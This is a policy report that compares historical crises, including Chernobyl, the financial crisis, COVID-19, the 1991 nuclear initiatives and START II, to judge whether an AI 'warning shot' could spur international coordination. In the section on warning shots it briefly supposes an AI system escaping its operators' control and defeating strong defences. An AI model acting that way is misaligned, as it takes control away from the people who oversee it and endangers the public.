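The 2008 financial crisis began in the American mortgage market and wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values worldwide. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers and understood how trouble spreads between banks. Governments made the G20, a group of large economies, their main forum for economic coordination and turned the Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board. Banking regulators agreed new capital requirements, known as Basel III. Much of this is still in place. Under one of the new rules, a bank automatically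 faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements once its importance to the financial system passes a set score, so officials don't have to win a new political argument each time.

None of these arrangements is a treaty, so counting only treaties as success would miss them. Wilkinson and colleagues also point out that poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules, because the institutions that wrote them belonged mostly to rich countries.

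WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted hospitals in the British National Health Service. By the evening of the first day, a security researcher had stopped it from spreading by buying an internet domain name. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Investigators later attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea.

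After the attack, Britain centralised its response to cyber crises, but little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues say that the attack helped clarify which targets states should leave alone, though UN experts had been developing those norms since 2015. They attribute the limited international change to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction. Kingdon's account suggests another reason, which is that one person appeared to have solved the problem by that evening.

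COVID-19 was both large and urgent. Estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020, but governments only agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and only adopted one in 2025. The United States stayed out, and the parties postponed the details of how to share dangerous pathogens and the benefits from research on them. Wilkinson and colleagues blame disputes over where the virus came from, the politicisation of scientific expertise, and the WHO's lack of any means of enforcement. The SARS outbreak of 2003 was tiny by comparison, yet two years later governments strengthened the international rules on reporting disease.

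### Conditions for an agreement

Five conditions help explain the differences between these cases:

- **Institutions.** A body with technical expertise and the trust of rival states can convene them and draft a text quickly.
- **Attribution.** The evidence makes clear what caused the harm.
- **Cross-border harm.** Several countries suffer directly, so each has its own reason to negotiate.
- **Political alignment.** Governments' incentives to cooperate outweigh their rivalry and their domestic opposition.
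- **Available solutions.** A technical or legal answer exists that governments can use soon.

Wilkinson and colleagues offer four factors. *Framing* determines whether people see an isolated failure or a shared threat. *Authority* must be temporarily concentrated in people whom others accept, so that they can get past the usual vetoes. *Institutional pathways*, such as legal mandates and existing forums, turn decisions into action. *Incentives* must stay aligned long enough for the reform to last.

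In both lists, institutions built before the crisis matter a great deal but achieve little if powerful states want different things. Attribution and framing are also related, since it is hard to present a danger as shared while people argue about who caused it. The larger difference between the lists is when anyone can check their conditions. An observer can find out today whether a forum and a draft exist, but good framing and accepted authority are mostly visible only after the response has worked. This makes the four factors more exposed to hindsight bias.

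Wilkinson and colleagues add that the prospects for coordination are best when harm hits all major powers equally, as the financial crisis did. The other cases support this only weakly. COVID-19 hit every major power, but they still blamed one another. Chernobyl's fallout harmed Europe far more than America or China, yet both countries sent experts to Vienna.

The following table applies the five conditions to the seven cases. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably go the other way.

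| Case | Capable institution | Clear attribution | Serious cross-border harm | Major powers willing | Solution ready | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Advisory guidelines after 5–6 years |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in 5 months |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Voluntary plan in 6 months |
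| Ozone hole | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Binding cuts in 28 months |
| Financial crisis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Stronger board and bank rules |
| WannaCry | No | Only later | Yes | No | Software repair only | Existing norms reaffirmed |
| COVID-19 | Weak | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Treaty after 5 years, without the US |

### How far the cases can be trusted

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven. The cases aren't a random sample either. Wilkinson and colleagues chose theirs for variety in scale and type of response, which is a sensible way to look for ideas but can't establish how often a crisis leads to an agreement. Famous cases also tend to be the ones that were followed by action.

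The effects of severity and preparation are also hard to separate. Chernobyl was far worse than Three Mile Island, and it happened after the IAEA had written its guidelines, so either difference could explain why only Chernobyl led to treaties. The guidelines were also partly a result of Three Mile Island. Fukushima was severe and followed good preparation, but it led only to a voluntary plan, which is decent evidence that severity and preparation together are not enough to produce a treaty.

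Of the factors in the table, the willingness of the major powers matches the strength of the result most closely. Observers usually infer willingness from what governments signed, so the match is partly circular. Fukushima is an exception, because diplomats described the American and Russian resistance while the talks were still going on.

Countries can also reach agreements without a disaster. Twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and the Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967. Both restricted military activity in places where no catastrophe had happened. Wilkinson and colleagues think that governance rarely comes from foresight alone, but they cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, which had been fully drafted for years before it gained political support. Antarctica and outer space were easier cases than AI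 in one important way, because states were giving up options they had hardly begun to use, while AI already brings its leading developers money and military advantage.

### What an AI incident would offer

An AI incident would most easily meet the condition of cross-border harm, because software runs on networks that span countries, and a failure at one large provider could affect banks and hospitals in many places at once. The condition of having suitable institutions is much further from being met. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues found no international body that seemed well suited to handling a global AI crisis. They saw the government institutes that test AI systems as strong candidates to become trusted authorities, but thought the institutes would need formal roles in a crisis. They were also pessimistic about political alignment, because they thought the United States had no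 incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty and China could not accept outside access to its companies' confidential models.

Attribution is the most complicated condition. After Chernobyl, foreign governments only needed to know where the radiation came from, and a Swedish power station could measure it without Soviet permission. After an AI incident, investigators would want to know which system acted, who was running it, and whether it malfunctioned, followed a bad instruction or had been hijacked. A private company would hold most of the evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues note that AI companies have commercial reasons to withhold information about their systems, and that the science of explaining how a model reached its output is still developing. A rival government might not believe the company's account even if it was complete and honest.

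Disputes about what caused an incident do the most damage to the strongest proposals, because those proposals require governments to agree on more. A duty to warn other governments requires them to accept only that something dangerous came from a particular place. A shared testing standard requires some agreement about what kind of failure it was. A cap on development requires them to believe that the danger comes from the capability of the systems and that better management won't remove it. The ozone case offers some hope, because governments accepted limits while the cause of the ozone hole was uncertain, but by then they had more than ten years of research on the general mechanism of ozone depletion.

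Clear attribution can also give other countries an excuse not to act. Berthold Moser, a lawyer writing in 1989, pointed out that Chernobyl's reactor design was so risky that hardly any other country had authorised one. Western governments could easily conclude that their own plants were different. Similarly, Washington could blame an accident at a Chinese AI company on Chinese carelessness, and Beijing could do the same after an accident at an American one.

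### When a warning shot speeds up a race

Governments can learn from an AI incident both that the technology is dangerous, which is a reason to limit it, and that it is powerful, which is a reason to get ahead. Perry and Uuk made a similar point about a "Sputnik moment". A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how the balance can tip.

Suppose a government thinks an unrestrained race has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, which it counts as a loss of 1,000. Its expected loss is 20, so it will race if it expects to gain 30 by staying ahead. If an accident persuades it that the chance is 4%, the expected loss rises to 40 and limits become attractive. But if the same accident also convinces it that the technology is more valuable, raising the expected gain to 60, its net gain from racing grows from 10 to 20. It will then race harder than before, even though it believes the danger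 has doubled.

On this reasoning, the most useful warning shot for cooperation would reveal much danger and little new power, such as a damaging failure caused by an unreliable system. An AI system that escapes its operators' control and defeats strong defences would be more frightening, but military planners might also want its capabilities. The risk of attracting military interest is highest when a demonstration involves no accident.

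The first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, probably made it much harder to revive UN talks on atomic energy, but the talks had already failed. From 1946 a UN commission considered an American plan to put dangerous activities under international management and a rival Soviet plan to ban atomic weapons. According to the IAEA's *Years in Review*, the Soviet test signalled an arms race and effectively ended the commission's role. By the end of 1952 Britain had tested a bomb and the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb. However, the same timeline lists the commission as inactive since July 1949, before the Soviet test.

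### Whether to rely on one

The case for planning around a warning shot is that little else seems likely to move the leading powers. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that competition makes binding coordination nearly impossible in ordinary times, but that in a crisis governments decide faster and opponents are less able to block action. They don't want a crisis, and they say past ones have not reliably led to good governance. But governments often adopt rules of some kind afterwards, and who has prepared can affect what those rules are.

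The objections are stronger if "relying" means putting off other efforts until a crisis comes. The first serious AI accident might be too large to serve as a warning, or small enough for an engineer to repair in an afternoon, as with WannaCry. It might also happen in circumstances that let each side blame the other. Even a clear and frightening event could produce only a voluntary plan, as Fukushima did. And a crisis helps little unless institutions and drafts already exist.

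It is easier to justify preparing for a warning shot than relying on one to happen. A draft on incident warnings takes little effort to write and could also be offered at a scheduled summit or after a change of government. Preparing for a cap on development is riskier, because it would take years of technical work on verification, and the Fukushima case suggests that the countries with the largest industries could still refuse the cap.

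## The months after the August 1991 coup

Accidents and scientific discoveries opened the windows described so far. A failed coup in the Soviet Union opened another in August 1991, and governments used it to make the fastest nuclear cuts in history. On 18 August hard-line Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his villa in Crimea, and the next morning they announced that they had taken over. Eight Soviet republics had been due to sign a treaty on 20 August that would have made the country a looser confederation. Until the coup collapsed on 21 August, American officials didn't know whether Gorbachev, the plotters or the general staff controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal.

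After the coup, President George H.W. Bush started the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives without asking Congress. Two senators pushed through the Nunn-Lugar programme with little help from him.

### From the coup to the two speeches

Bush was on holiday in Maine during the coup, and he told his aides there to start drawing up a disarmament proposal. At a National Security Council meeting on 5 September, he asked his advisers for new and concrete ideas. He announced the resulting proposal 22 days later.

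The advisers worried most about tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms used on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells, mines and depth bombs. These weapons were small, numerous and widely scattered, so they were easier to steal or move than the warheads on long-range missiles. By September it also looked likely that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan would become independent and inherit the nuclear weapons on their territory (Koch, 2018, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*).

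On the morning of 27 September Bush telephoned Gorbachev, who had received a letter outlining the plan and had asked his defence and foreign ministries for a first analysis. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991), the call lasted 28 minutes. Gorbachev checked that the United States was acting on its own and only inviting the Soviet Union to take steps. He said that too much was unclear for him to answer except "in principle", but that his answer was positive. He also asked about nuclear testing and the other nuclear powers. Bush said that the plan didn't cover testing and that he wasn't asking Britain or France to do anything. In a treaty negotiation, either subject could have taken months. Bush gave his speech that evening.

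A week later an American team flew to Moscow to explain the plan and press for a good response. The team arrived around midday on 5 October, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry soon gave the team's leader a copy of the speech Gorbachev would deliver that night. In it, Gorbachev matched most of the American measures and added some of his own.

Koch calls this method "unilateral-reciprocal" because one state takes a step on its own and invites the other to match it, without a treaty. Bush was ready to carry out all of his measures whatever Moscow did, except his proposals for joint talks and for an agreement to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

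A second round followed after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Bush announced more cuts on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, replied the next day. The table combines both rounds, and most of its figures come from Koch.

| | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based tactical weapons | Destroy all: about 1,000 artillery shells and 700 missile warheads in Europe, and 400 of the two kinds at home | Destroy all artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and mines (no numbers given) |
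| Air-defence warheads | No commitment | Move all to central storage and destroy some; in January, destroy half |
| Naval tactical weapons | Take all off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy about half | Take all off the same kinds of ships and aircraft; destroy some; in January, destroy a third |
| Tactical bombs | Cut those in Europe from about 1,400 to 700, according to press reports of a NATO decision in October | In January, destroy half |
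| Long-range forces on alert | Stand down all bombers and 450 missiles | Stand down all bombers and 503 missiles, 134 of them with multiple warheads |
| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missile programmes and a short-range missile for aircraft; in January, stop the B-2 bomber at 20 aircraft and end production of Peacekeeper missiles and a submarine warhead | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers; in January, end production of two bombers and of existing long-range cruise missiles |
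| Other steps | None | Retire three more missile submarines, go down to 5,000 long-range warheads instead of the 6,000 allowed, and stop nuclear tests for a year |

The total US nuclear stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 in December 1994. Koch says this was the largest reduction in so short a time in US nuclear history.

Some of the concessions required little sacrifice. Earlier in September the US Senate had voted against funding the three missile programmes that Bush then cancelled. The Soviet Union had already planned to retire the submarines, and it probably couldn't have kept 6,000 long-range warheads anyway. This helps to explain how quickly the exchange happened, because neither leader had to defeat anyone who badly wanted these particular weapons. The exchange still had value, since each government gave up the option of changing its mind quietly.

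### What had been prepared

Very little in Bush's package was new. In April 1991 civilian officials at the Pentagon finished a long review of the American nuclear war plan and concluded that the military could cover its targets with far fewer weapons. That spring General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also proposed scrapping nuclear artillery. His staff had studied the shells and found them expensive and trouble-prone, and accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. Corin reports in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the Pentagon's policy staff, especially its head, Paul Wolfowitz, strongly opposed the idea. The Army and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney also opposed it, and the proposal stalled until September.

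Other parts of Bush's initiatives were older. Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, had wanted to get rid of nuclear cruise missiles on ships since the mid-1980s. In May 1990 Bush had dropped plans for a new short-range missile and new artillery warheads in Europe, and two months later NATO's leaders called for removing nuclear artillery from the continent under an agreement with Moscow. The National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. Nuclear Pullback in 1991 Matched by Rapid Soviet Cuts* (2016) adds that the initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years before. This is partly why the Soviet government could agree in eight days.

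Accounts differ on how the September package compared with these earlier plans. Corin writes that it went further than Scowcroft and the Joint Chiefs had advocated. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the Joint Chiefs' first draft was bolder than the final version and would have eliminated every tactical nuclear weapon at sea. Civilians in Cheney's office insisted on keeping many of the cruise missile warheads in storage, where they stayed until the Obama administration retired them. Both accounts can be true if Corin means what the chiefs had wanted before the coup. In that case, the coup revived an old proposal and, within a few weeks, moved the military well past its position from the spring.

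The Soviet military had also been preparing, which made the danger smaller than Washington thought. Corin says it had pulled its tactical weapons out of every republic except Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan by early 1991. Sokov and Potter describe the withdrawal as unfinished in September, and say Moscow's main concern was weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus, where the Popular Front of Azerbaijan had tried to seize some. On either account, American officials were acting on partly outdated information. In Kingdon's terms, a window's opening depends on the problem officials see, so the outdated information hardly affected whether this one opened. It does matter for judging the result, because some of the weapons Bush hoped to bring under control were already back in Russia.

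### Why it took weeks

By this report's definition, lead time starts with the coup on 19 August. Bush announced his measures 39 days later, and Gorbachev replied on day 47. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range weapons, had taken from 1982 until 31 July 1991 to negotiate. A new negotiation even a tenth as long would have continued past 25 December, when the Soviet Union dissolved.

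Bush involved very few people in preparing the plan. The State Department, which would normally have had a large part in any arms control proposal, joined only at the last moment. Close allies learned of the plan on the day of the speech, and only at the highest level. Bush asked for their reactions, but they had no time to request changes. In Moscow, a small team from the defence and foreign ministries wrote the Soviet response.

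The president had also settled the question that blocked Powell in the spring. An official who opposes a study can delay it indefinitely, but after 5 September the same officials were working to a deadline on a proposal that Bush had personally requested. They could no longer stop it, though they could still change its contents, as the argument over cruise missiles shows.

Bush and Gorbachev saved the most time by not negotiating an agreement. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011) describes officials looking for a mix of American moves that might lure Gorbachev into reciprocating, because a treaty would take too long. In terms of Putnam's two-level game, neither president had to defend a shared text at home. Each needed approval only for his own cuts, most of which he could order himself.

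The two sides met for nine hours on 6 October. The National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991), a translation of the Soviet minutes, shows that the Americans firmly kept the meeting from becoming a negotiation. Their leader, Under Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew, said they only wanted to understand the practical substance of each other's measures. He offered to tell Moscow regularly when and how the United States was destroying its weapons, and assumed the Soviets would do the same.

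The minutes also show where the method stopped working. The Soviet delegation proposed putting tactical aircraft bombs into central storage as well, which would have taken American nuclear weapons in Europe out of service. Bartholomew said he was personally intrigued but that the Pentagon would receive the idea "without much joy", and nothing came of it.

The American proposal to scrap all land-based missiles with multiple warheads also failed to win Soviet agreement that day. General Ladygin of the Soviet delegation said that the two countries had about the same number of long-range warheads in total. The United States had twice as many on submarines and three times as many on bombers, and the Soviet Union made up the difference with land-based missiles. If both sides gave those up, he argued, the Americans would be ahead by two to one overall.

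Parallel steps are easiest when both governments have similar things they can do without. When their forces differ, an equal step can leave one of them worse off, and they have to bargain over compensation. The United States and Russia later negotiated a ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads in START II, but the treaty never took effect.

AI coordination has the same difficulty. If the United States leads in computing power and China leads in another area, the same pledge could require one of them to give up much more than the other.

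### Two attempts in Congress

Bush's measures did not help the Soviet Union pay for guarding, moving and destroying its weapons. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, had flown to Moscow just after the coup and asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the nuclear forces. Gorbachev said that he had, but Nunn wasn't convinced.

Les Aspin, who chaired the equivalent committee in the House of Representatives, wanted to spend $1 billion of the defence budget on food and medicine for the Soviet Union. Nunn wanted to help convert Soviet arms factories and dismantle weapons. In the autumn they combined their ideas and added them to the annual defence bill late, while the two chambers were settling their differences over it.

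Nunn and Aspin made their proposal at a bad time. The United States was coming out of a recession, and on 5 November Harris Wofford, a Democrat who had campaigned on health care and the domestic economy, won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania that his party had been expected to lose. Politicians read the result as a warning against spending money abroad. The White House gave the proposal little support, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew it in mid-November.

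That same month, Harvard researchers Kurt Campbell, Ashton Carter, Steven Miller and Charles Zraket published *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of what could happen to the Soviet arsenal as the country broke up. They treated the weapons as a single system of people, codes, transport and storage sites that depended on a working state. They argued that the state's collapse could create several new nuclear powers at once and put warheads or bomb material within reach of people who had never had them.

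On 19 November Carter presented the findings to Nunn and to Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana with a long record in foreign policy. David Hamburg of the Carnegie Corporation, which had paid for much of this work, helped bring them together. Two days later Carter repeated the briefing at a breakfast the senators held for colleagues from both parties.

The new proposal was for $400 million to help the Soviet Union and its successors secure and destroy weapons. Congress added $100 million to transport humanitarian aid. The Senate approved the $400 million by 86 to 8 on 25 November. The House agreed two days later without a recorded vote, and Bush signed the law on 12 December.

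Congress would not support the first version in mid-November but passed the second within two weeks, although the Soviet Union had not changed much in between. Nunn and Lugar had roughly halved the cost, found support in both parties, and changed what the money was for. The first version looked like foreign aid in a recession, while the second paid for destroying weapons that had been aimed at American cities. The Harvard study gave them evidence for the second description. Kingdon's example of buses for disabled people shows how much a label can matter. We can't tell how much each of these changes contributed, since they all happened at once.

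Nunn, Lugar and Carter closely fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs. Carter did the preparatory work outside government, then went to the Pentagon in 1993 to help run the programme.

Congress voted quickly, but officials spent very little in the first year. The law let the Pentagon use money that Congress had already given it for other purposes, so every dollar for Soviet warheads came out of some American programme. Officials also had to negotiate agreements with each new state. The programme later became one of the most durable results of the period. It lasted in its original form in Russia until 2013 and helped to deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads across the former Soviet Union.

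### Three republics give up their warheads

When the Soviet Union dissolved, it left long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus 81, besides thousands of tactical ones. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, so the other three countries couldn't simply use the weapons. But the missiles were on their soil, and Ukraine in particular had engineers who might in time have found a way to use them without Moscow's codes.

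Officials from all three republics had been on the Soviet side at the talks in Moscow on 6 October, before the Soviet Union dissolved. In December their leaders agreed that the tactical weapons should go to Russia by 1 July 1992.

In March 1992 Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, stopped the shipments because he doubted that Russia was destroying the warheads. They resumed the next month after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians observe the work, and the last warheads left in early May. Koch thinks Gorbachev may have had this problem in mind in October 1991. A republic might refuse to hand over weapons that would enlarge Russia's arsenal, but would find it easier to give them up to be destroyed as part of an exchange with the United States. If so, the initiatives helped to settle a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, which were both still part of the Soviet Union when Bush spoke.

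The strategic weapons took much longer. START was a treaty with the Soviet Union, so the United States and the successor states had to decide who was now bound by it. On 23 May 1992, in Lisbon, the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed a protocol that made them all parties to START. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". In separate letters, the three promised to eliminate all nuclear weapons on their territory within START's seven-year reduction period.

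Belarus joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994. Ukraine's parliament wanted more in return, and in November 1993 it approved START with conditions, including one that would have let Ukraine keep most of the warheads for the time being. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia. In return, Ukraine would receive fuel for its nuclear power stations in exchange for the warheads' uranium, American money for the dismantling, and assurances about its security. Ukraine's parliament voted in November 1994 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Ukraine became a party on 5 December in Budapest. The United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum there promising to respect its borders, and START took effect the same day.

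The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus in November 1996, leaving Russia as the only nuclear state among the successors. This was more than five years after the coup, although the presidents had announced their cuts within 47 days of it. Nunn-Lugar money mattered in those years because the United States could offer it each time a government hesitated. It was available because Congress had voted for it before anyone knew which governments would need persuading.

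One part of the bargain, the security assurances to Ukraine, failed. The Budapest memorandum had no means of enforcement, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. People still argue about whether Ukraine could have kept a working arsenal, and what the consequences would have been. But any government now asked to give up a strategic technology in return for assurances can consider this precedent.

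### What the initiatives left out

Gorbachev's reply on 5 October included an offer to negotiate a binding, verified treaty on tactical weapons. Sokov and Potter point out that this offer is often overlooked. The United States wasn't prepared to take it up, and the Soviet Union dissolved within three months. The presidents' pledges therefore had no legal force and came without inspections or agreed figures for each side's initial stockpile.

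The first dispute was over the meaning of "central storage", where both sides had promised to put some naval weapons. American officials took it to mean places far from the bases where ships and aircraft could pick the weapons up. In Russia it meant any store run by the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the defence ministry that looks after nuclear warheads, and some of those stores are at naval bases. In 2007 the head of the directorate said that Russia no longer kept such weapons on ships but could put them back if necessary. A negotiator would probably have asked for a definition. The same problem seems even more likely with AI, where officials might promise to limit "frontier models" or "deployment" without agreeing on what those words cover.

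Missing figures caused the second problem. Russia has said since 2004 that it cut the Soviet tactical stockpile by 75%, but it hasn't said how large the stockpile was. Joshua Handler, a Princeton researcher whose estimates Corin reports, put it somewhere between 15,000 and 21,700 weapons in 1991. A 75% cut would leave about 3,750 to 5,400 weapons.

The same uncertainty explains much of the disagreement over the total size of the cuts. Corin says the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, while Sokov and Potter put the reduction at 25,000 or more. Handler estimated that by 2001 the United States had gone from 7,165 to 1,670 and Russia was down to 3,590. On his figures, the total reduction was between 16,900 and 23,600, a range due entirely to uncertainty about how many the Soviet Union started with. The American figures don't quite agree either, since the United States was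 supposed to have 850 warheads for its Lance missiles but had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

At first the two governments sent each other detailed reports on their progress. Russia's reports became steadily less informative, and then the exchange stopped. NATO and Russia began sharing percentages in 1997 but stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999. The United States finished its cuts in 2003, five years late, partly because a single plant in Texas does all its dismantling. In 2004 Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by the initiatives, which one official called a gesture of goodwill. Sokov and Potter think Russia continued its reductions anyway and, two or three years later, completed those it had promised. In 2018 the Russian foreign ministry said the initiatives remained "fully relevant".

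The American government has since accused Russia of breaking some of its promises, but without inspections neither side can prove its case. In 2023 Russia and Belarus announced that Russian tactical weapons were going back to Belarus, 31 years after the last ones had left.

Sokov and Potter still judge the initiatives a success, because they produced deeper cuts than any treaty has and the reductions survived changes in the political climate. Everyone Koch had interviewed for an earlier case study agreed, mainly because the United States had been willing to make its own cuts in any case. Her interviewees had taken part in the policy, so they were likely to judge it favourably. Still, their standard is reasonable for the American half, because a government that gives up only what it no longer needs loses little if the other side cheats. This defence would not apply to a cap on AI development,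 where each side would be giving up something it wanted.

### Preparation or Soviet weakness

Some sceptics think the initiatives changed very little and attribute the arms cuts to Soviet decline. Corin cites Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, who said in 1999 that the Soviet weapons in question would have become obsolete and been dismantled anyway. The United States had also been retiring tactical weapons before Bush's speech.

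Decline certainly made Moscow willing to cut. Gorbachev was losing power at home, and he needed to improve his standing with Washington and save money. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) reports that the documents the Archive released include internal Soviet estimates of how much the cuts would save. Bush, in turn, hurried because he feared a Soviet collapse. But even if the totals would eventually have been the same, the timing made a difference. Russian warheads that were going to be obsolete by the end of the decade could still have been in Ukraine in 1993, when its parliament was trying to keep the strategic ones.

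In the spring of 1991, Powell's proposal was ready and the Soviet Union was already in serious trouble, but Cheney's Pentagon turned the proposal down. Preparation and a slow decline were not enough without a shock. Congress considered the question twice in November, both times after the coup and with the Soviet Union weakening, but acted only when Nunn and Lugar came back with a better case. These were not experiments, but they suggest that Soviet weakness decided whether the governments were willing to act, and preparation decided how much they got done before December.

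Two later American presidents tried the same method with a Russia that was not collapsing. In November 2001 George W. Bush offered to cut long-range warheads by about two-thirds without a formal agreement, citing his father's initiatives as a model. Vladimir Putin agreed to match the cuts but wanted a treaty, and the two signed a very short one in May 2002. In January 2013 Barack Obama proposed that he and Putin jointly declare a lower limit of 1,000 warheads each, which would have avoided a Senate vote. The proposal was simple and needed no new verification system, but Moscow refused to discuss it unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

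## How signed treaties were lost: START II and the nuclear test ban

Unlike the nuclear cuts of 1991, two later treaties needed legislatures' approval. Leaders signed both, but the policy window closed before either could take effect, and neither has entered into force since. The United States and Russia signed START II, the second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, at the start of 1993, and the nuclear powers signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996.

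### START II: quick to sign

The collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 opened the window for START II. Boris Yeltsin's new government wanted Western money and partnership, and it accepted a ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which Soviet officials had resisted in October 1991. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*, the United States and Russia agreed on a warhead ceiling on 17 June 1992 and began drafting the treaty immediately. They signed it 200 days later, on 3 January 1993, when George H.W. Bush had 17 days left in office. Yeltsin called it "the treaty of hope", according to the foreword to Pikayev's *Rise and Fall of START II* (1999).

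The drafters could work this fast because START I already contained most of the definitions, counting rules and procedures they needed. The Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance* notes that these carried over except where START II explicitly changed them. The limits came in two phases, and the original deadline for the second was 1 January 2003.

| Deployed long-range warheads, each side | First phase | Final limit |
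|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,800–4,250 | 3,000–3,500 |
| On submarine missiles | 2,160 | 1,700–1,750 |
| On land-based missiles with multiple warheads | 1,200 | 0 |
| On heavy land-based missiles | 650 | 0 |

START II's main achievement was its ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads. A missile in a fixed silo is easy to find, and if it carries ten warheads, an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two of its own. In a crisis, the missile's owner therefore has a reason to fire it before losing it. Bush had called multiple warheads "the most destabilizing strategic weapons", according to *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002).

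Submarines are much harder to find, so the treaty let their missiles keep multiple warheads. This suited the United States. General Ladygin had complained in 1991 that it had twice as many warheads on submarines as the Soviet Union.

### Seven years in the Duma

START II couldn't take effect before START I, which Ukraine held up until December 1994. Yeltsin didn't send START II to the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, until June 1995. Six months later the Communists, who led the opposition to the treaty, became the largest party there. The US Senate consented on 26 January 1996 by 87 votes to 4, according to Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 619*.

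The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000) describes cost as one of the objections to the treaty. Without its multiple-warhead missiles, Russia's force would shrink to about 1,500 warheads by 2010 as old weapons wore out. To stay level with the United States, it would have to build hundreds of single-warhead missiles. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the Duma's defence committee, put the number at 500 to 700 and the cost at $40–50 billion.

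Deputies also complained about "downloading", meeting the limits by taking warheads off a missile instead of destroying it. A country could generally remove no more than four warheads per missile. An American Minuteman III with three warheads could be reduced to one and stay in its silo. Most of Russia's multiple-warhead missiles carried ten, so removing four would leave six, and Russia would have to destroy the missile. By one Russian calculation, the United States could keep 2,000 of the removed warheads in storage, ready to put back.

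Many supporters of ratification agreed that the terms favoured the United States, but argued that having no treaty would be worse, since the Russian arsenal was shrinking anyway and only a treaty would make the American one shrink too. In March 1997 Bill Clinton and Yeltsin tried to help them by outlining a START III limiting each side to 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, which Russia could match without a large building programme. But negotiations on it would start only once START II was in force. Opponents replied that the United States would then have little reason to finish START III, because it would already have what it wanted. This fear was reasonable, and it applies to any deal that offers the weaker side better terms later.

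The Duma came close to voting several times. Most of the details in this table come from the Congressional Research Service.

| When observers expected a vote | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| After the 1996 elections in both countries | Deputies gave US Defense Secretary William Perry a hostile reception in October, and many objected to NATO's plans to enlarge | Many American analysts stopped expecting approval |
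| By June 1998 | Yeltsin forced the Duma to accept Sergei Kiriyenko as prime minister | Many deputies refused to take up Yeltsin's other priorities |
| December 1998 | The Communists demanded a law on paying for nuclear forces, then the United States and Britain bombed Iraq | The Duma put off the debate until spring |
| 2 April 1999 | NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo in late March | The Duma cancelled the debate, and a year passed |
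| April 2000 | The Communists had lost seats, and Vladimir Putin had replaced Yeltsin | The Duma approved the treaty, with conditions |

Before Putin came to power, the Duma came closest to ratifying START II in December 1998. Alexander Pikayev, a former adviser to the Duma's defence committee, wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *START II* (1998) that the chances of ratification were higher than ever before and that 18 or 25 December looked realistic. The bombing of Iraq began on 16 December, two days before the first of those dates.

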